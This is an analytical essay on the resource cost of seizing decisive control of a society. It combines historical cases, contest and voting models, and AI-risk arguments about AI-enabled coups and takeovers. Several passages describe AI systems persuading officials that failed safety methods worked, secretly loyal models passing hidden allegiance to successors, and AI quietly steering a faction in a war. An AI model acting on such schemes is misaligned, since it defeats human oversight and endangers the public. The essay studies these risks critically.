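# The small resource cost of acquiring decisive influence over a civilization

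## What decisive influence is and how its cost is counted

Decisive influence over a society is enough control over its main decisions that the rest of society can no longer reverse that control by ordinary means, such as elections, court rulings, strikes or firing officials. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) hold that a person, a faction or an AI system could gain such influence over a state, or even the world, with a tiny share of the state's or the world's resources. Much of the evidence on this claim comes from economic history and political science and does not concern AI.

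The known costs of gaining decisive influence differ enormously. Between 1998 and 2000, Peru's secret-police chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, neutralised parliament, the courts and most of television for a few million dollars a month, a figure McMillan and Zoido (2004) worked out from his receipts and videotapes in *How to Subvert Democracy*. Wars of conquest have cost vastly more, and Germany and Japan lost theirs. According to the economic historian Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, Germany was already putting nearly a quarter of its national output into war in 1939, and probably three quarters in 1944. Japan's share rose from 22 per cent to three quarters over the same years.

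These cases are not directly comparable. Montesinos worked from inside a state, for a president who already held office, and drew much of his money from government budgets. Germany and Japan fought foreign armies whose governments had strong reasons to resist. Much of the dispute about cheap takeovers is over how much of the gap in cost those differences explain.

### The argument in three steps

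Stripped of its examples, the argument for cheap takeover goes like this:

1. Control over a large society runs through a small number of points.
2. Those points are cheap to take, compared with the resources that they direct.
3. Someone can therefore take control while the totals of output, spending and deaths barely move.

A point of this kind is a *pivotal position*: an office, channel or facility whose holder can direct or block far more resources than it takes to buy or run the position itself. Examples include command of the capital's garrison, editorial control of the only news broadcast that most people watch, and an administrator's account on the network that runs a power grid. A large data centre may be another, because it holds *compute*, the computing power (mostly specialised chips) that developers use to train and run AI systems. An infantry company has plenty of force but controls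 only its own weapons, so it is not pivotal unless it guards somewhere like the presidential palace.

Each step can fail while the others hold. A minister may sign an order that thousands of officials then ignore, in which case those officials held the control all along. A position may be pivotal and also expensive, because its holder knows what it is worth or because rivals are bidding for it. And a seizure that takes few resources could still set off a civil war, a run on the currency or a mass flight of people, all of which would show up in the totals. The third step is only that the totals *need not* move, so a single well-documented case would be enough to establish it. Forecasting a quiet takeover requires the stronger claim that the totals probably would not move, which takes far more evidence.

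### Seizing, holding and the point of no return

*Seizing* is gaining decisive influence, and *holding* is keeping it against resistance over years. The two can require very different amounts of resources, as the Second World War shows. Until the end of 1941 or a little later, in Harrison's account, Germany and Japan inflicted overwhelming defeats on a richer coalition through surprise, speed and the fighting power of their armies. By 1942 the Axis powers controlled territories with a prewar population of nearly 350 million. Then the war became one of attrition, and the Axis lacked the economy to keep what it had taken. The great powers on the Allied side had about twice the output of their Axis counterparts in 1941 and 3.3 times as much in 1944.

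The Peruvian case is similar but smaller in scale, since the regime collapsed in 2000 after a cable channel that Montesinos had not bribed aired a tape of him paying a politician. On a strict reading of the definition, it is doubtful that he ever had decisive influence, because a broadcast and a public outcry, both ordinary means, were enough to bring him down. This complicates any tally of seizures that took few resources, because a seizure that opponents undo within a few years may have taken so few because it was incomplete.

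The *point of no return* is the time after which people have lost most of their ability to prevent a lasting loss of control. The term comes from *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, where the AI forecaster Kokotajlo uses it for the day when humanity loses most of its ability to reduce the risk from AI, though he adds that it would probably be a drawn-out period. This date may differ from the date when some actor gains decisive influence, because it depends on what everyone else has lost. On Kokotajlo's account, the point of no return could come when developers deploy a dangerous system, when its training ends, or years earlier, long before anyone could identify a new ruler.

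He also sets a low threshold for a takeover. An AI system with aims of its own would only have to neutralise the people trying to stop it, after which delay would work in its favour. It would not have to command armies or control a president. Such a takeover would take fewer resources, because persuading officials to ignore a small group of critics is a far smaller job than running a country. This threshold also broadens the definition of decisive influence to include an actor who can block every attempt at reversal, even if he decides little else.

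Kokotajlo's historical example is European expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, and he thinks it was fairly clear by then whose culture and people would dominate the world. Growth in world output did not pick up until around 1850. He warns against leaning heavily on the analogy. Another reason for caution is that conquest and epidemics had killed a large part of the population of the Americas by 1700, yet estimated world output kept to its old trend, so a steady trend in world output does not rule out a catastrophe.

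### What the totals can register

*Aggregate statistics* are totals for a country or the world, such as output, spending and deaths. The one that comes up most often in arguments about AI is *gross world product*, the value of everything that the world's economies produce in a year. The World Bank's definition, which FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* reproduces, adds up the value that all resident producers add, with an adjustment for taxes and subsidies on products. (FRED is the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.)

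That sum does not depend on who gives the orders. If a new ruler takes over a ministry and its clerks draw the same pay, measured output does not change. A bribe only transfers money, so it adds nothing to output either. A takeover changes the total only through its effects on production, when factories stop, investors leave, or workers flee or die.

The money spent on a takeover would be too small to show up in figures for world output. World output was $118.2 trillion in 2025 at market exchange rates, according to the International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). In October 2026 the IMF raised its forecast of that year's growth from 3.0 to 3.1 per cent, as reported in Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). That tenth of a percentage point, the smallest change the published forecast can show, is worth nearly $120 billion.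 A takeover that cost $40 million a year, roughly the Peruvian rate, would come to about one three-thousandth of that amount.

An invader could ruin a mid-sized economy while barely affecting gross world product. Ukraine's output fell by 28.8 per cent in 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion, while world output grew by 3.8 per cent, according to the IMF. A large war can also raise output. American output in 1944 was nearly twice its 1938 level, on Harrison's figures, because the war effort had put a huge stock of idle capacity to work. Assessing a war's cost therefore requires looking at output, spending and deaths together, both in the target country and worldwide.

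### The counting rule

A takeover requires money, people, compute and time. These should be counted separately because one does not readily convert into another. A billionaire cannot buy loyal officers in a week, or chips that another company has already reserved. A conspiracy with plenty of money may still fail because it needs forty people to keep a secret.

Each cost should be stated both as a share of the target's resources and as a share of the world's, because targets differ so much in size. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), a chart of the IMF's October forecasts, puts American output in 2026 at $32.64 trillion out of a world total of just over $128 trillion, and lists dozens of countries that produce less than $100 billion. A billion dollars is about 0.003 per cent of American output and 0.0008 per cent of the world's. For each of those small economies it is more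 than one per cent of output, comparable to a serious item in the national budget.

The natural comparisons for people are the target's population or its armed forces, and for compute they are the chips in the country and in the world. Time has no world total, so the useful comparison is with how long opponents need to notice what is happening and act on it. A two-year plan may be fast if the legislature is slow to respond, but hopeless if it is alert.

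The IMF's figure for world output in 2025 is $118.2 trillion at market exchange rates and $210.3 trillion at purchasing-power parity, which corrects for the fact that a dollar buys more in poor countries. Switching between the two changes a cost's share of world output by less than a factor of two, which is negligible when the costs being compared differ by factors of thousands.

The cost of acquiring decisive influence should include failed attempts, which a collection of famous successes leaves out. If each attempt costs *c* and independently succeeds with probability *p*, the average spending per success is *c*/*p*. For example, if an attempt to seize power costs $1 million and works one time in ten, each success costs $10 million on average. Even this figure is too low, because people who fail to seize power rarely get to keep trying.

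### Own outlay and borrowed assets

The last part of the rule is to distinguish two kinds of resources. *Own outlay* is the money, people and equipment that the would-be ruler supplies. *Borrowed assets* are resources belonging to others (allies, armies, offices, companies) that the would-be ruler comes to direct.

In an invented example, a general turns the army he already commands against his government. The country produces $100 billion a year and spends $2 billion of it on an army of 50,000. The general has a hundred confederates and spends $1 million on safe houses and promises, and the coup takes one night. His own spending is a thousandth of one per cent of national output, and less than one part in a hundred million of the world's. The army he uses costs two per cent of national output every year, which taxpayers had been paying since long before he planned the coup.

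The relevant cost depends on the question. For the general deciding whether to try, it is the small number, plus the risk to his life. For anyone asking how easily *someone* could take over that country, the small number is misleading, because it applies only to a person who already has the command. An outsider would have to build a rival force, spend a career rising to the general's post, or win over the person who holds it. The general's million dollars was enough only because the army already existed and obeyed him. If the soldiers had stayed in their barracks, he would have been put on trial.

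So a finding that someone's own outlay was tiny shows only that insiders can sometimes take a great deal with very little. Whether outsiders can do the same depends on what resources it takes to become an insider, and records of coups and bribery seldom include these.

Borrowed assets can also lose value when they are seized. During the Second World War, Germany extracted between 30 and 40 per cent of the national product of France, the Netherlands and Norway. It got far less, and sometimes next to nothing, from the poorer farming regions of eastern Europe, which German leaders had expected to make the country self-sufficient. Harrison notes that incomes fell wherever the Axis powers conquered, and that extraction grew harder. An estimate that credits a conqueror with everything the conquered country produced before the war will therefore be too high.

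The distinction between spending one's own resources and directing other people's matters most for AI. A software system owns nothing, so it would have to borrow practically everything it might use to gain power, including its developer's chips, its users' accounts and the money of whoever employs it. Its own outlay would be tiny almost by definition, which is little evidence of how easy gaining power would be. Kokotajlo imagines a single AI system that costs a million dollars a day to run and acts as the power behind a political faction. That is about $365 million a year, or 0.0003% of world output in 2025, but somebody would have to keep paying it and supplying the chips. A more useful measure is how much of other people's property such a system could direct before they took it back.

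### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models of contests and votes can show which assumptions make a small outlay sufficient. Histories of conquest, records from captured states and datasets of coups (illegal attempts by people inside a state, often soldiers, to remove its ruler) can show whether a small outlay has ever been enough, and the coup datasets can also show how often it was not. Growth and casualty figures can show whether the totals changed. Persuasion experiments, counts of who holds the world's compute, and tests and incidents in which AI systems broke into networks can show how hard it is to take particular pivotal positions today. The budgets of governments and occupiers help show what it costs to keep control. Nobody has yet taken control of the world, so judging whether capturing one state or laboratory would be enough to do so requires all of this evidence.

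## The argument that control is cheap, and the case against it

Kokotajlo published his essay in December 2020 to dispute AI forecasters' use of world output to judge how far off dangerous AI was. One common definition of transformative AI was software that could make the world economy grow ten times as fast. Some people reasoned that such software must be at least five years away, because AI was not yet adding noticeably to growth. Kokotajlo argued that forecasters should care about the point of no return instead, and that it could easily arrive while growth still looked normal.

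### An argument about timing

His reasoning has four premises:

1. A sharp rise in world growth would be an effect of advances in AI. Fusion power or space mining could do the same in principle, but he thinks that very unlikely within twenty years.
2. A point of no return that AI brings about would also be an effect of advances in AI.
3. The skills that let AI speed up the economy may not be the skills that let it take control.
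4. The delay between having the skills and seeing the effect may differ between the two cases.

The two events could therefore come years apart, in either order. Anyone who expects them at about the same time has to show both that the skills develop together and that the delays are similar.

Suppose AI gains the skills to speed up the economy in year *a*, and the effect takes *m* years to show. It gains the skills for a takeover in year *b*, and the takeover takes *n* years. The point of no return comes before the growth whenever *b* + *n* is less than *a* + *m*. If the economic skills arrive in 2030 but take six years to spread through factories and offices, growth picks up in 2036. If the takeover skills arrive in 2033 and need one year, humans lose control by 2034, before growth picks up, even though those skills came later. If the two delays were swapped, growth would pick up in 2031,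 eight years before the takeover.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, and the other two state only that something *may* be so. This makes the conclusion, that world output is an unreliable warning signal, safe but modest. Nothing so far suggests that a takeover would probably come before growth picks up, since a person who knew nothing about the four quantities would have no grounds for betting on either order. Kokotajlo accepts this, calling his arguments inconclusive and saying that the point of no return could come just as growth picks up, or even years afterwards.

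### Why a takeover might come first

He gives three reasons to think an AI could win a political or military struggle before it transformed the economy.

Kokotajlo argues that the skills needed to win in politics or war might be easier to build into AI than the skills needed to speed up a whole economy, because AI has surprised people before by mastering supposedly hard skills ahead of supposedly easy ones. But those surprises are a reason to distrust every prediction, including Kokotajlo's, about which skills AI will master first.

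His point about price is more solid. New AI abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems and get cheaper later. To speed up the world economy, AI must do a large number of jobs for less than people charge, but an AI political adviser does not have to be cheap. A faction that hopes to win control of a state could justify the million dollars a day that Kokotajlo imagines for such a system, even though an ordinary business could not. In another of his scenarios, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought, or about $88 million for a year of non-stop thinking. A few well-placed copies could matter a great deal while barely affecting the economy. This argument holds only if a few copies are enough and someone with power listens to them. The scenario also relies on borrowed assets on a national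 scale, since the government takes over the computing centres.

The third consideration is speed. Economic change requires people to design and test products, build factories and chip plants, and compete with established firms that paid off their fixed costs long ago. Wars are often over sooner, though Kokotajlo concedes that they can also take longer, and he suspects that politics is faster still. But this comparison leaves out the fact that people actively resist takeovers, while few try to stop a new factory. Software also spreads much faster than factories do, so economic change may take less time than he supposes.

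Kokotajlo's low threshold for a takeover matters here because an AI has only to neutralise its opponents, whom he described in 2020 as a tiny group of researchers and "weirdos" who wrote blog posts. If a developer's method for making its AI safe had failed and nobody had noticed, the AI would only have to help convince the people in charge that the method had worked and that the critics were paranoid, as plenty of respected people would already be saying. He also describes a version in which the AI isn't scheming, and a company or government project that dismisses the risk uses its AI tools to win the argument.

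Winning the debate gets harder as the critics gain numbers and standing, so a description from 2020 cannot support the argument that control takes few resources today. The argument also assumes that time favours the AI once the critics have lost. Developers often retire their models for ordinary commercial reasons, and a model that had won the debate might be gone within a year. Its aims would outlast it only if the same faulty method produced its successor.

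Kokotajlo considers the objection that there are many more ways to be economically useful than to seize power, so growth should pick up before a takeover becomes possible. He replies that growth would rise noticeably only if AI automated an unusually large share of human tasks, say 30 per cent. He thinks that by then AI could well have mastered enough tasks to make at least one kind of takeover possible. The 30 per cent figure is only an illustration, and his reply depends on which tasks it includes. If AI automates paperwork and programming early but negotiation, deception and command late, growth would still pick up first. He also grants that the market value of the leading AI companies would be a much better signal than world output, because investors can react before production changes.

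### The case that a takeover needs a large share

Kokotajlo was arguing against a view he attributed to Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, two researchers who write about the effects of advanced AI. In his paraphrase, an entity needs more power than the rest of the world combined to take over the world, so it must either start out enormous, as a major state does, or outgrow everyone else.

Their own statements are milder. Christiano wrote a guest passage for Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for her online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The post covered *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others in the world. Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread. A small group with a technical lead still does research more slowly than everyone else together, and it usually sells or leases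 what it has, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. Even in wartime, allies share technology until only a handful of blocs remain. He thought a small group could escape this pattern only through a huge jump in productivity, roughly 10,000-fold for a team with a billion-dollar budget, which he considered conceivable but unlikely.

Multiplying a billion dollars by 10,000 gives $10 trillion, or about 8 per cent of world output in 2025. Christiano said in the comments under the post that such a gain would leave the team with only a modest fraction of the total, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. His threshold was therefore less than everyone else's resources combined. The multiple needed also depends heavily on the team's starting budget, since a project with $100 billion would reach the same $10 trillion with a hundredfold gain.

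Grace's view was no closer to the paraphrase. In her notes to the post, she observed that AI systems could together be more capable than all of humanity without dominating anyone, because their copies might work for many different owners. She thought a lone inventor of writing would have been unwise to hoard it and try to seize power alone. When a commenter suggested that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs, Grace replied that the country was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group inside it would have struggled to do the same.

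Another commenter told Christiano that his requirement was too strong, because a well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. A project could also steal wealth instead of producing it. Christiano answered that stealing on that scale requires being better at theft than everyone else, and that AI looked better suited to production than to war. He thought a dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets taken by force than to get away with taking other people's.

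Confiscation is a serious obstacle for an AI, which owns nothing, but owners can take resources back only if they know they are losing them. In a later comment on the same page, Kokotajlo suggested that an AI takeover might look like a war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them on strategy. The other factions would then be fighting an army and might never identify an AI whose hardware they should seize.

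Christiano did allow that a small actor could win if the importance of some resource changed abruptly. A company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could then find itself with 90 per cent. He thought this not too likely, and even less likely if people saw the change coming.

The dispute therefore turned to the speed of AI's arrival, which forecasters call *takeoff*. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano expects a slow one, in which the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, whereas at 3 per cent it takes more than 23 years. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blog Astral Codex Ten's account of a debate on the subject.

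If Christiano is right about the speed of AI takeoff, there would be a very clear signal in world output before AI became powerful enough to overwhelm everyone by sheer capability. But people might still lose control before then. Kokotajlo's $10,000-an-hour scenario satisfies Christiano's test, because that AI is too expensive to transform the economy at once and growth rises by stages, yet the point of no return comes near the beginning. The two therefore disagree less about growth than about whether a moderately powerful AI, or people using one, could take control through a few pivotal positions.

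### Replacing the people a ruler needs

Christiano compares one group's resources with everyone else's. A later argument concerns the people a ruler cannot do without. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make it in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report published in April 2025 by Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy. Even dictators, they write, depend on soldiers, civil servants and a working population. Any of these people can refuse an order, leak it, carry it out badly or go on strike, which limits what a ruler can do. Sufficiently advanced AI could do their work and so remove the limit.

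In their account, it could do so through three risk factors. The first is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. A president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey him. If the designers never specify what the robots should do when his orders break the law, he may have an army that will stage a coup. The second is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could order its systems to build a hidden allegiance to him into the next generation. That generation would pass the allegiance on to later ones, until some of them ran weapons or government offices. The third is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might have the only systems with superhuman skill in strategy, hacking or weapons design. If many rival groups had such systems, they could hold one another in check.

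A minority of the army might be enough for a would-be ruler to seize power. Davidson defended this claim later in 2025 in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP. Filan objected that a third of an army ought to lose to the other two thirds. Davidson agreed that it would if the larger part knew its members were all on the same side. But he said that soldiers who are unsure of one another may side with whoever seems to be winning, so a tenth of the forces could be enough if it took the right buildings and nobody contradicted its announcement. He also said that if 10 per cent of military AI systems were secretly loyal to one person and the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis, that person would win.

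This would be a very small outlay, but mostly because someone else had already paid for the army. The report describes four routes to a coup with military AI. Three of them, bad command rules, hidden loyalties and hacking, require the state to have already put autonomous weapons into wide use at public expense. On the fourth, someone secretly builds a private force. In the report's example, a company first raises trillions of dollars and fills factories with robots. Investment on that scale would show up in national accounts long before the coup, so this route gives much less support than the others to the claim that a takeover need not be visible in economic totals.

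The report's authors are explicit that all three risk factors depend on AI far beyond what existed when they wrote. The scenarios draw, in different combinations, on:

- AI that outperforms top human experts, for the same amount of computation, in fields such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and cyber offence;
- robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers;
- AI that can carry out AI research with no human staff, so that nobody is there to notice tampering;
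- hidden loyalties that survive an audit, whereas in 2025 researchers could train models to deceive, but the deception was basic and easy to discover;
- enough compute to run millions or billions of such workers by 2030, an estimate that assumes AI as efficient as the human brain.

A sitting leader who dismantles the checks on his own power needs the fewest of the items listed above, because he already has an office, a party and a police force. Davidson told AXRP that mature democracies have proved robust against military coups but less so against this gradual kind of takeover, and he named Venezuela and Hungary. AI could help such a leader outmanoeuvre his opponents and replace reluctant officials without any armed robots. The list describes AI in April 2025, and AI has changed quickly since, so each item needs checking against current tests.

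### Objections to the coup argument

The report raises several objections to its own argument. Armies will be cautious about handing weapons to machines, and the methods for finding hidden loyalties will improve along with the methods for hiding them. The report replies that a war scare could rush deployment, and that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting. Both replies are plausible, but the report doesn't estimate how likely either situation is. It also says that countermeasures could reduce the risk to very low levels. It recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers and split control among several commanders, and that developers train AI to refuse illegal orders. A machine that refuses would restore the check that disobedient soldiers provide today. But the law is often unclear in a constitutional crisis, and leaders may not want weapons that make legal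 judgements.

A ruler who replaces human followers with AI also needs that AI to be loyal. According to Forethought's report, systems that only appear loyal might carry out the coup and later take power for themselves.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) are sceptical for a different reason. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, they break scenarios of AI catastrophe into steps and ask for separate evidence at each one. Evidence that AI can cause serious disruption, for example, is not evidence that people would fail to recover from it. Handing decisions to machines does not amount to losing control either, because people may keep the right to overrule the machines and the means to replace them. In the coup scenarios, a successful hack or a very persuasive chatbot would therefore support one step, and the others would still need evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki agree with Kokotajlo, however, that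 permanent loss of control need not begin with a disaster. People could gradually lose their influence over civilisation while remaining alive and even prosperous, and the loss would not show up in totals of output and deaths.

Holding power raises its own difficulties. Davidson cites a case in Ghana in which military rulers had to hand back power because discontent was so widespread. He argues that they could not run the country without the rest of society, whereas rulers with powerful enough AI might replace the people who refused to cooperate. That would require automating most of an economy, a much larger task than automating the offices needed to seize power, and growth would very probably change along the way. Seizing power with few resources and holding it with few resources may therefore depend on different technologies that arrive years apart.

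Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which is explicitly speculative, explores whether the country leading in AI could dominate without attacking anybody, by outgrowing all the others. Unlike a quiet takeover, this would be easy to see in world output.

### The premises that evidence can test

Argument alone can show that a small actor need not match everyone else's resources to take control, because it can direct resources that others own. It cannot show how often that works or how quickly the owners react. Nor can it establish the order in which AI will acquire its skills, and there the historical record gives little help either. Many of the other premises are ordinary factual claims:

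1. People cooperate with whoever they expect to win, so a small push in the right place can shift a whole army or legislature. Formal models can show when this follows and when it does not.
2. Small forces have taken over much larger societies with only a modest advantage. Kokotajlo leans on the European conquests for this, and the claim weakens if epidemics or large allied armies did most of the work.
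3. A few bribed or well-placed people can disable a state's courts, parliament and press.
4. A minority of the armed forces can carry out a coup. The test has to include the coups that failed.
5. Output, spending and deaths barely change after such seizures.
6. AI can change the minds of people who matter, including officials and soldiers, and does it better than human persuaders can.
7. A few organisations hold most of the world's compute, and a few people inside them can decide how to use it.
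8. AI systems can break into well-defended networks and keep their access long enough to exploit it.
9. Governing against resistance takes many people and a lot of money, and machines could sharply reduce both.
10. Whoever captures the leading country or AI laboratory can extend that control to the rest of the world before others stop them.

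## Models of contests and votes

The share of resources a group needs to win depends on how much of their own resources its opponents use. Two formal models make this dependence exact. Economists use a contest function to model struggles in which each side spends effort to beat the other. For votes, the geneticist Lionel Penrose published a model in 1946 that shows how far a small, disciplined bloc can sway a large electorate. In both models, a tiny group can have good odds, but only under assumptions that are easy to overlook.

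### The contest function

The economist Gordon Tullock used a contest function to study rent-seeking, in which people spend money to win a favour such as a monopoly licence. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that the same formula could describe battles, election campaigns, strikes and lawsuits. With an adjustment for how well each side uses its resources, an attacker's chance of winning is:

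(*qa*)ᵐ / ((*qa*)ᵐ + *f*ᵐ)

Here *a* is the attacker's share of the society's total resources, and *f* is the share that the defenders mobilise in time to matter. The multiplier *q* is the attacker's relative effectiveness, so *q* = 2 means each unit of the attacker's resources is as effective as two of the defenders'. The exponent *m*, which Hirshleifer calls the mass effect parameter, sets how strongly an advantage in resources affects the outcome.

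Suppose an attacker has a thousandth of the society's resources (*a* = 0.1%), uses them no better than anyone else (*q* = 1), and faces a society that mobilises everything (*f* = 100%). With *m* = 1, his chance is about 0.1%, the same as his share. If he is instead twice as effective (*q* = 2) and the defenders mobilise only 0.2% before the contest is decided (*f* = 0.2%), both sides have the same effective strength and his chance is 50%. The table keeps this attacker's effective strength at 0.2% and changes only the defence and the exponent *m*.

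| Share that defenders mobilise | Chance if *m* = 0.5 | Chance if *m* = 1 | Chance if *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 59% | 67% | 80% |
| 0.2% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 31% | 17% | 4% |
| 10% | 12% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 100% | 4% | 0.2% | 0.0004% |

Between the two worked cases, the attacker's effectiveness doubled while the defence shrank by a factor of 500, so almost all of the attacker's improvement came from defenders who did not mobilise. In the formula, a tenfold gain in *q* helps the attacker exactly as much as a tenfold fall in *f*. Mobilisation matters more only because, in ordinary experience, no group is hundreds of times as effective as its opponents, whereas most of a society's resources are idle on any given night.

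Advanced AI might break that pattern, but only if most of the defence is not mobilised. Against a fully mobilised world, even Christiano's small team, with its 10,000-fold gain in productivity, would have about an 8% chance of winning with *m* = 1 and under 1% with *m* = 2.

The exponent matters most to the weaker side. At *m* = 2, the attacker with *q* = 1 who faces full mobilisation has one chance in a million instead of one in a thousand. As *m* approaches zero, the result becomes a lottery in which effort makes no difference. As it grows without limit, the side with more effective force always wins, as in the engineer Frederick Lanchester's equations of combat. But a high *m* helps whichever side is stronger in the fight, which need not be the richer society. A plotter with twice the effective force of the few guards on duty has a 67% chance of winning at *m* = 1 and an 80% chance at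 *m* = 2.

The share *a* has to include borrowed assets as well as the attacker's own spending. If it covered only the general's own spending in the earlier invented example, *q* would have to be about 2,000 to account for the army he used.

### The paradox of power

So far *f* has been a given number. In *The Paradox of Power* (1991), Hirshleifer let each side choose how hard to fight. He found that poorer or smaller contenders often improve their position against richer ones, because they have good reason to put a larger share of what they own into the struggle. The richer side gains ground only when *m*, the decisiveness of conflict, is high enough.

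Heley (2022), in a reconstruction also called *The Paradox of Power*, sets out the equations. Each side divides its resources between production and fighting. Their output goes into a common pool, and the contest function determines how they split it. In the simplest version, their outputs add up and *m* = 1. If one side has 70 units of resources and the other 30, each does best by putting 25 units into fighting, given that the other does the same. The remaining 50 units produce the income, which they split equally, so the side that began with 30% of the resources ends with half the income. The poorer side puts 83% of its resources into fighting and the richer side 36%.

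Each side can win a larger share of the pool by diverting more resources to fighting, but this shrinks the pool. In this version, a unit diverted by either side shrinks the pool by the same amount. The two sides therefore face the same trade-off and choose the same effort, provided the poorer one has enough resources to do so.

A contender with 0.1% of the resources puts everything it has into fighting. The richer side's best reply is to devote only about 3% of total resources to fighting, because any more would reduce its production by more than the income it protected. The small side then gets 3.2% of the income, over thirty times its share of the resources. With *m* = 2 it gets about 0.6%.

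This is a reason to expect partial mobilisation even from defenders who see the attack coming, but a much weaker reason to expect a takeover. The prize in the model is a share of income, and Hirshleifer applies it to the political redistribution of income from rich to poor. If the 3.2% is instead a chance of taking everything, the small contender still fails about thirty times for each success. The model also treats the defenders as one person. Real defenders can each leave the work to others, and Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, report experiments in which people put less effort into a contest as members of a group than when playing alone. Such free-riding would push *f* below the level that is best for the defenders as a whole.

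### When defenders do nothing

Suppose the defenders do nothing at all. In the formula above, *f* = 0 gives the attacker a chance of 100% however little he spends. Hirshleifer thought this implausible in many real struggles, where the losers have refuges, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted. He proposed an alternative in which the chance depends on the difference between the two efforts:

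1 / (1 + exp(*k*(*f* − *qa*)))

The constant *k* has the same role as *m*, and exp is the exponential function. If both efforts are measured in percentage points of the society's resources and *k* is 0.04, one of the values that Hirshleifer plots, an attacker with an effective strength of 0.2% has a 1.8% chance of winning against full mobilisation. That is nine times the chance under the ratio formula at *m* = 1. Against no defence, the attacker's chance is 50.2%. In this version a tiny outlay hardly changes the attacker's chance, because it shifts the difference between the two efforts by only 0.2 of a point, whatever the defenders do.

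The difference formula also lets one side give up, which never happens in equilibrium with the ratio formula. In Hirshleifer's example, one contender values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first commits about 66 units, the second commits nothing, and the first gets 93% of the prize. So defenders who care less may rationally surrender, but the winner in this example still has to spend about a sixth of the prize's value to him.

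Neither formula gives the existing government any advantage for being in place. Both split the prize equally when nobody fights, whereas a government that nobody challenges normally stays in office. Jia and colleagues describe a third version that allows for a draw by adding a constant to the denominator. If a draw leaves the old government in charge, the constant measures inertia, such as clerks continuing to obey the orders they are used to. If the constant is equivalent to 1.6% of the society's resources and *m* = 1, an attacker of effective strength 0.2% has a 10% chance of winning against defenders who mobilise 0.2%. The chance is only 11% against defenders who mobilise nothing, so inertia alone would defeat most small attempts.

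### Estimating the numbers

Choosing between these versions would require data, and nobody has measured *q*, *f* or *m* for a takeover. According to Jia and colleagues, few studies estimate contest functions even where records are good. Effort is hard to observe, so researchers on war have used casualties or troop numbers instead, which leaves out morale, intelligence and supply. Effort also depends on how the contest is going. When Jia compared the formulas on professional basketball games, he dropped games in which one team led by at least 20 points after three quarters, because coaches then rest their best players. He also dropped games after 31 March, when some teams have little left to play for. The results can still be inconclusive. One comparison of two common formulas favoured the first on three data sets, and a later one favoured the second on all six of its data sets.

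Basketball has hundreds of games a season under the same rules, whereas successful takeovers are few and differ in almost everything. Many combinations of effectiveness, mobilisation and luck could also explain each takeover. If a force with 0.1% of a country's resources wins, it may have been a thousand times as effective as a fully mobilised defence, or only as effective as a defence that mobilised 0.1%. It may also have been lucky. The outcome alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart, but a record of who resisted and when might be.

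The function also treats *f* as a quantity that defenders supply, but soldiers deciding whether to resist may be playing a coordination game, in which each wants to do what he expects most of the others to do. In that case, a rumour could raise *f* from near zero to near its maximum.

### A disciplined bloc

Penrose's model of voting needs no assumption about effectiveness. Suppose a million people each vote yes or no by tossing a fair coin. The gap between the two sides will be less than 1,000 votes, or one standard deviation, about two thirds of the time. Now add a bloc of 1,000 people who always vote yes. They lose only if the coin-tossers favour no by more than 1,000, which happens about 16% of the time, so the bloc gets its way in about 84% of votes. A bloc of 2,000 gets its way in about 98%.

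If a million people vote by coin toss, a bloc of 1,000 voting together gets its way 84% of the time. Either side would win half the time without the bloc, so the bloc adds 34 percentage points, which is a large gain for 0.1% of the voters. The share needed falls as the electorate grows, because the necessary bloc increases only with the square root of the number of voters. Among 100 million coin-tossers, a bloc of 10,000, or 0.01%, would also get its way 84% of the time.

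The bloc's success, like the attacker's, depends on its opponents staying unorganised. If 1,000 voters commit to voting no, the chance goes back to 50%. Gelman and Katz prove that under random voting a coalition raises its own members' chance of casting the decisive vote but lowers the average for the whole population, so everyone outside it has a motive to respond. Gelman, writing alone, puts the best size for a coalition's own members at about 1.4 times the square root of the number of voters, or 1,400 in a million. He expects coalitions to keep forming and breaking up as voters try to keep their influence.

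### Voters who move together

The coin-tossing assumption is the basis of Penrose's proposal that a country's votes in an international council should grow with the square root of its population, as Grimmett notes in *On Influence and Compromise in Two-Tier Voting Systems*. Under random voting, large electorates produce very close results, so each of their voters has more influence than proportional weights would suggest.

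Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested whether larger electorates produce closer results. If voters tossed coins, the typical winning margin, as a proportion of the vote, would shrink with the square root of the electorate, so an electorate a hundred times larger would have a margin a tenth as big. They fitted a curve to the state results of American presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, with the margin proportional to a power of the number of voters. That power would be −0.5 under coin-tossing and 0 if the margin were unrelated to the size of the electorate. The best fit was −0.16. The powers for elections to state legislatures and both houses of Congress, and for national elections in Europe, were also closer to 0 than to −0.5.

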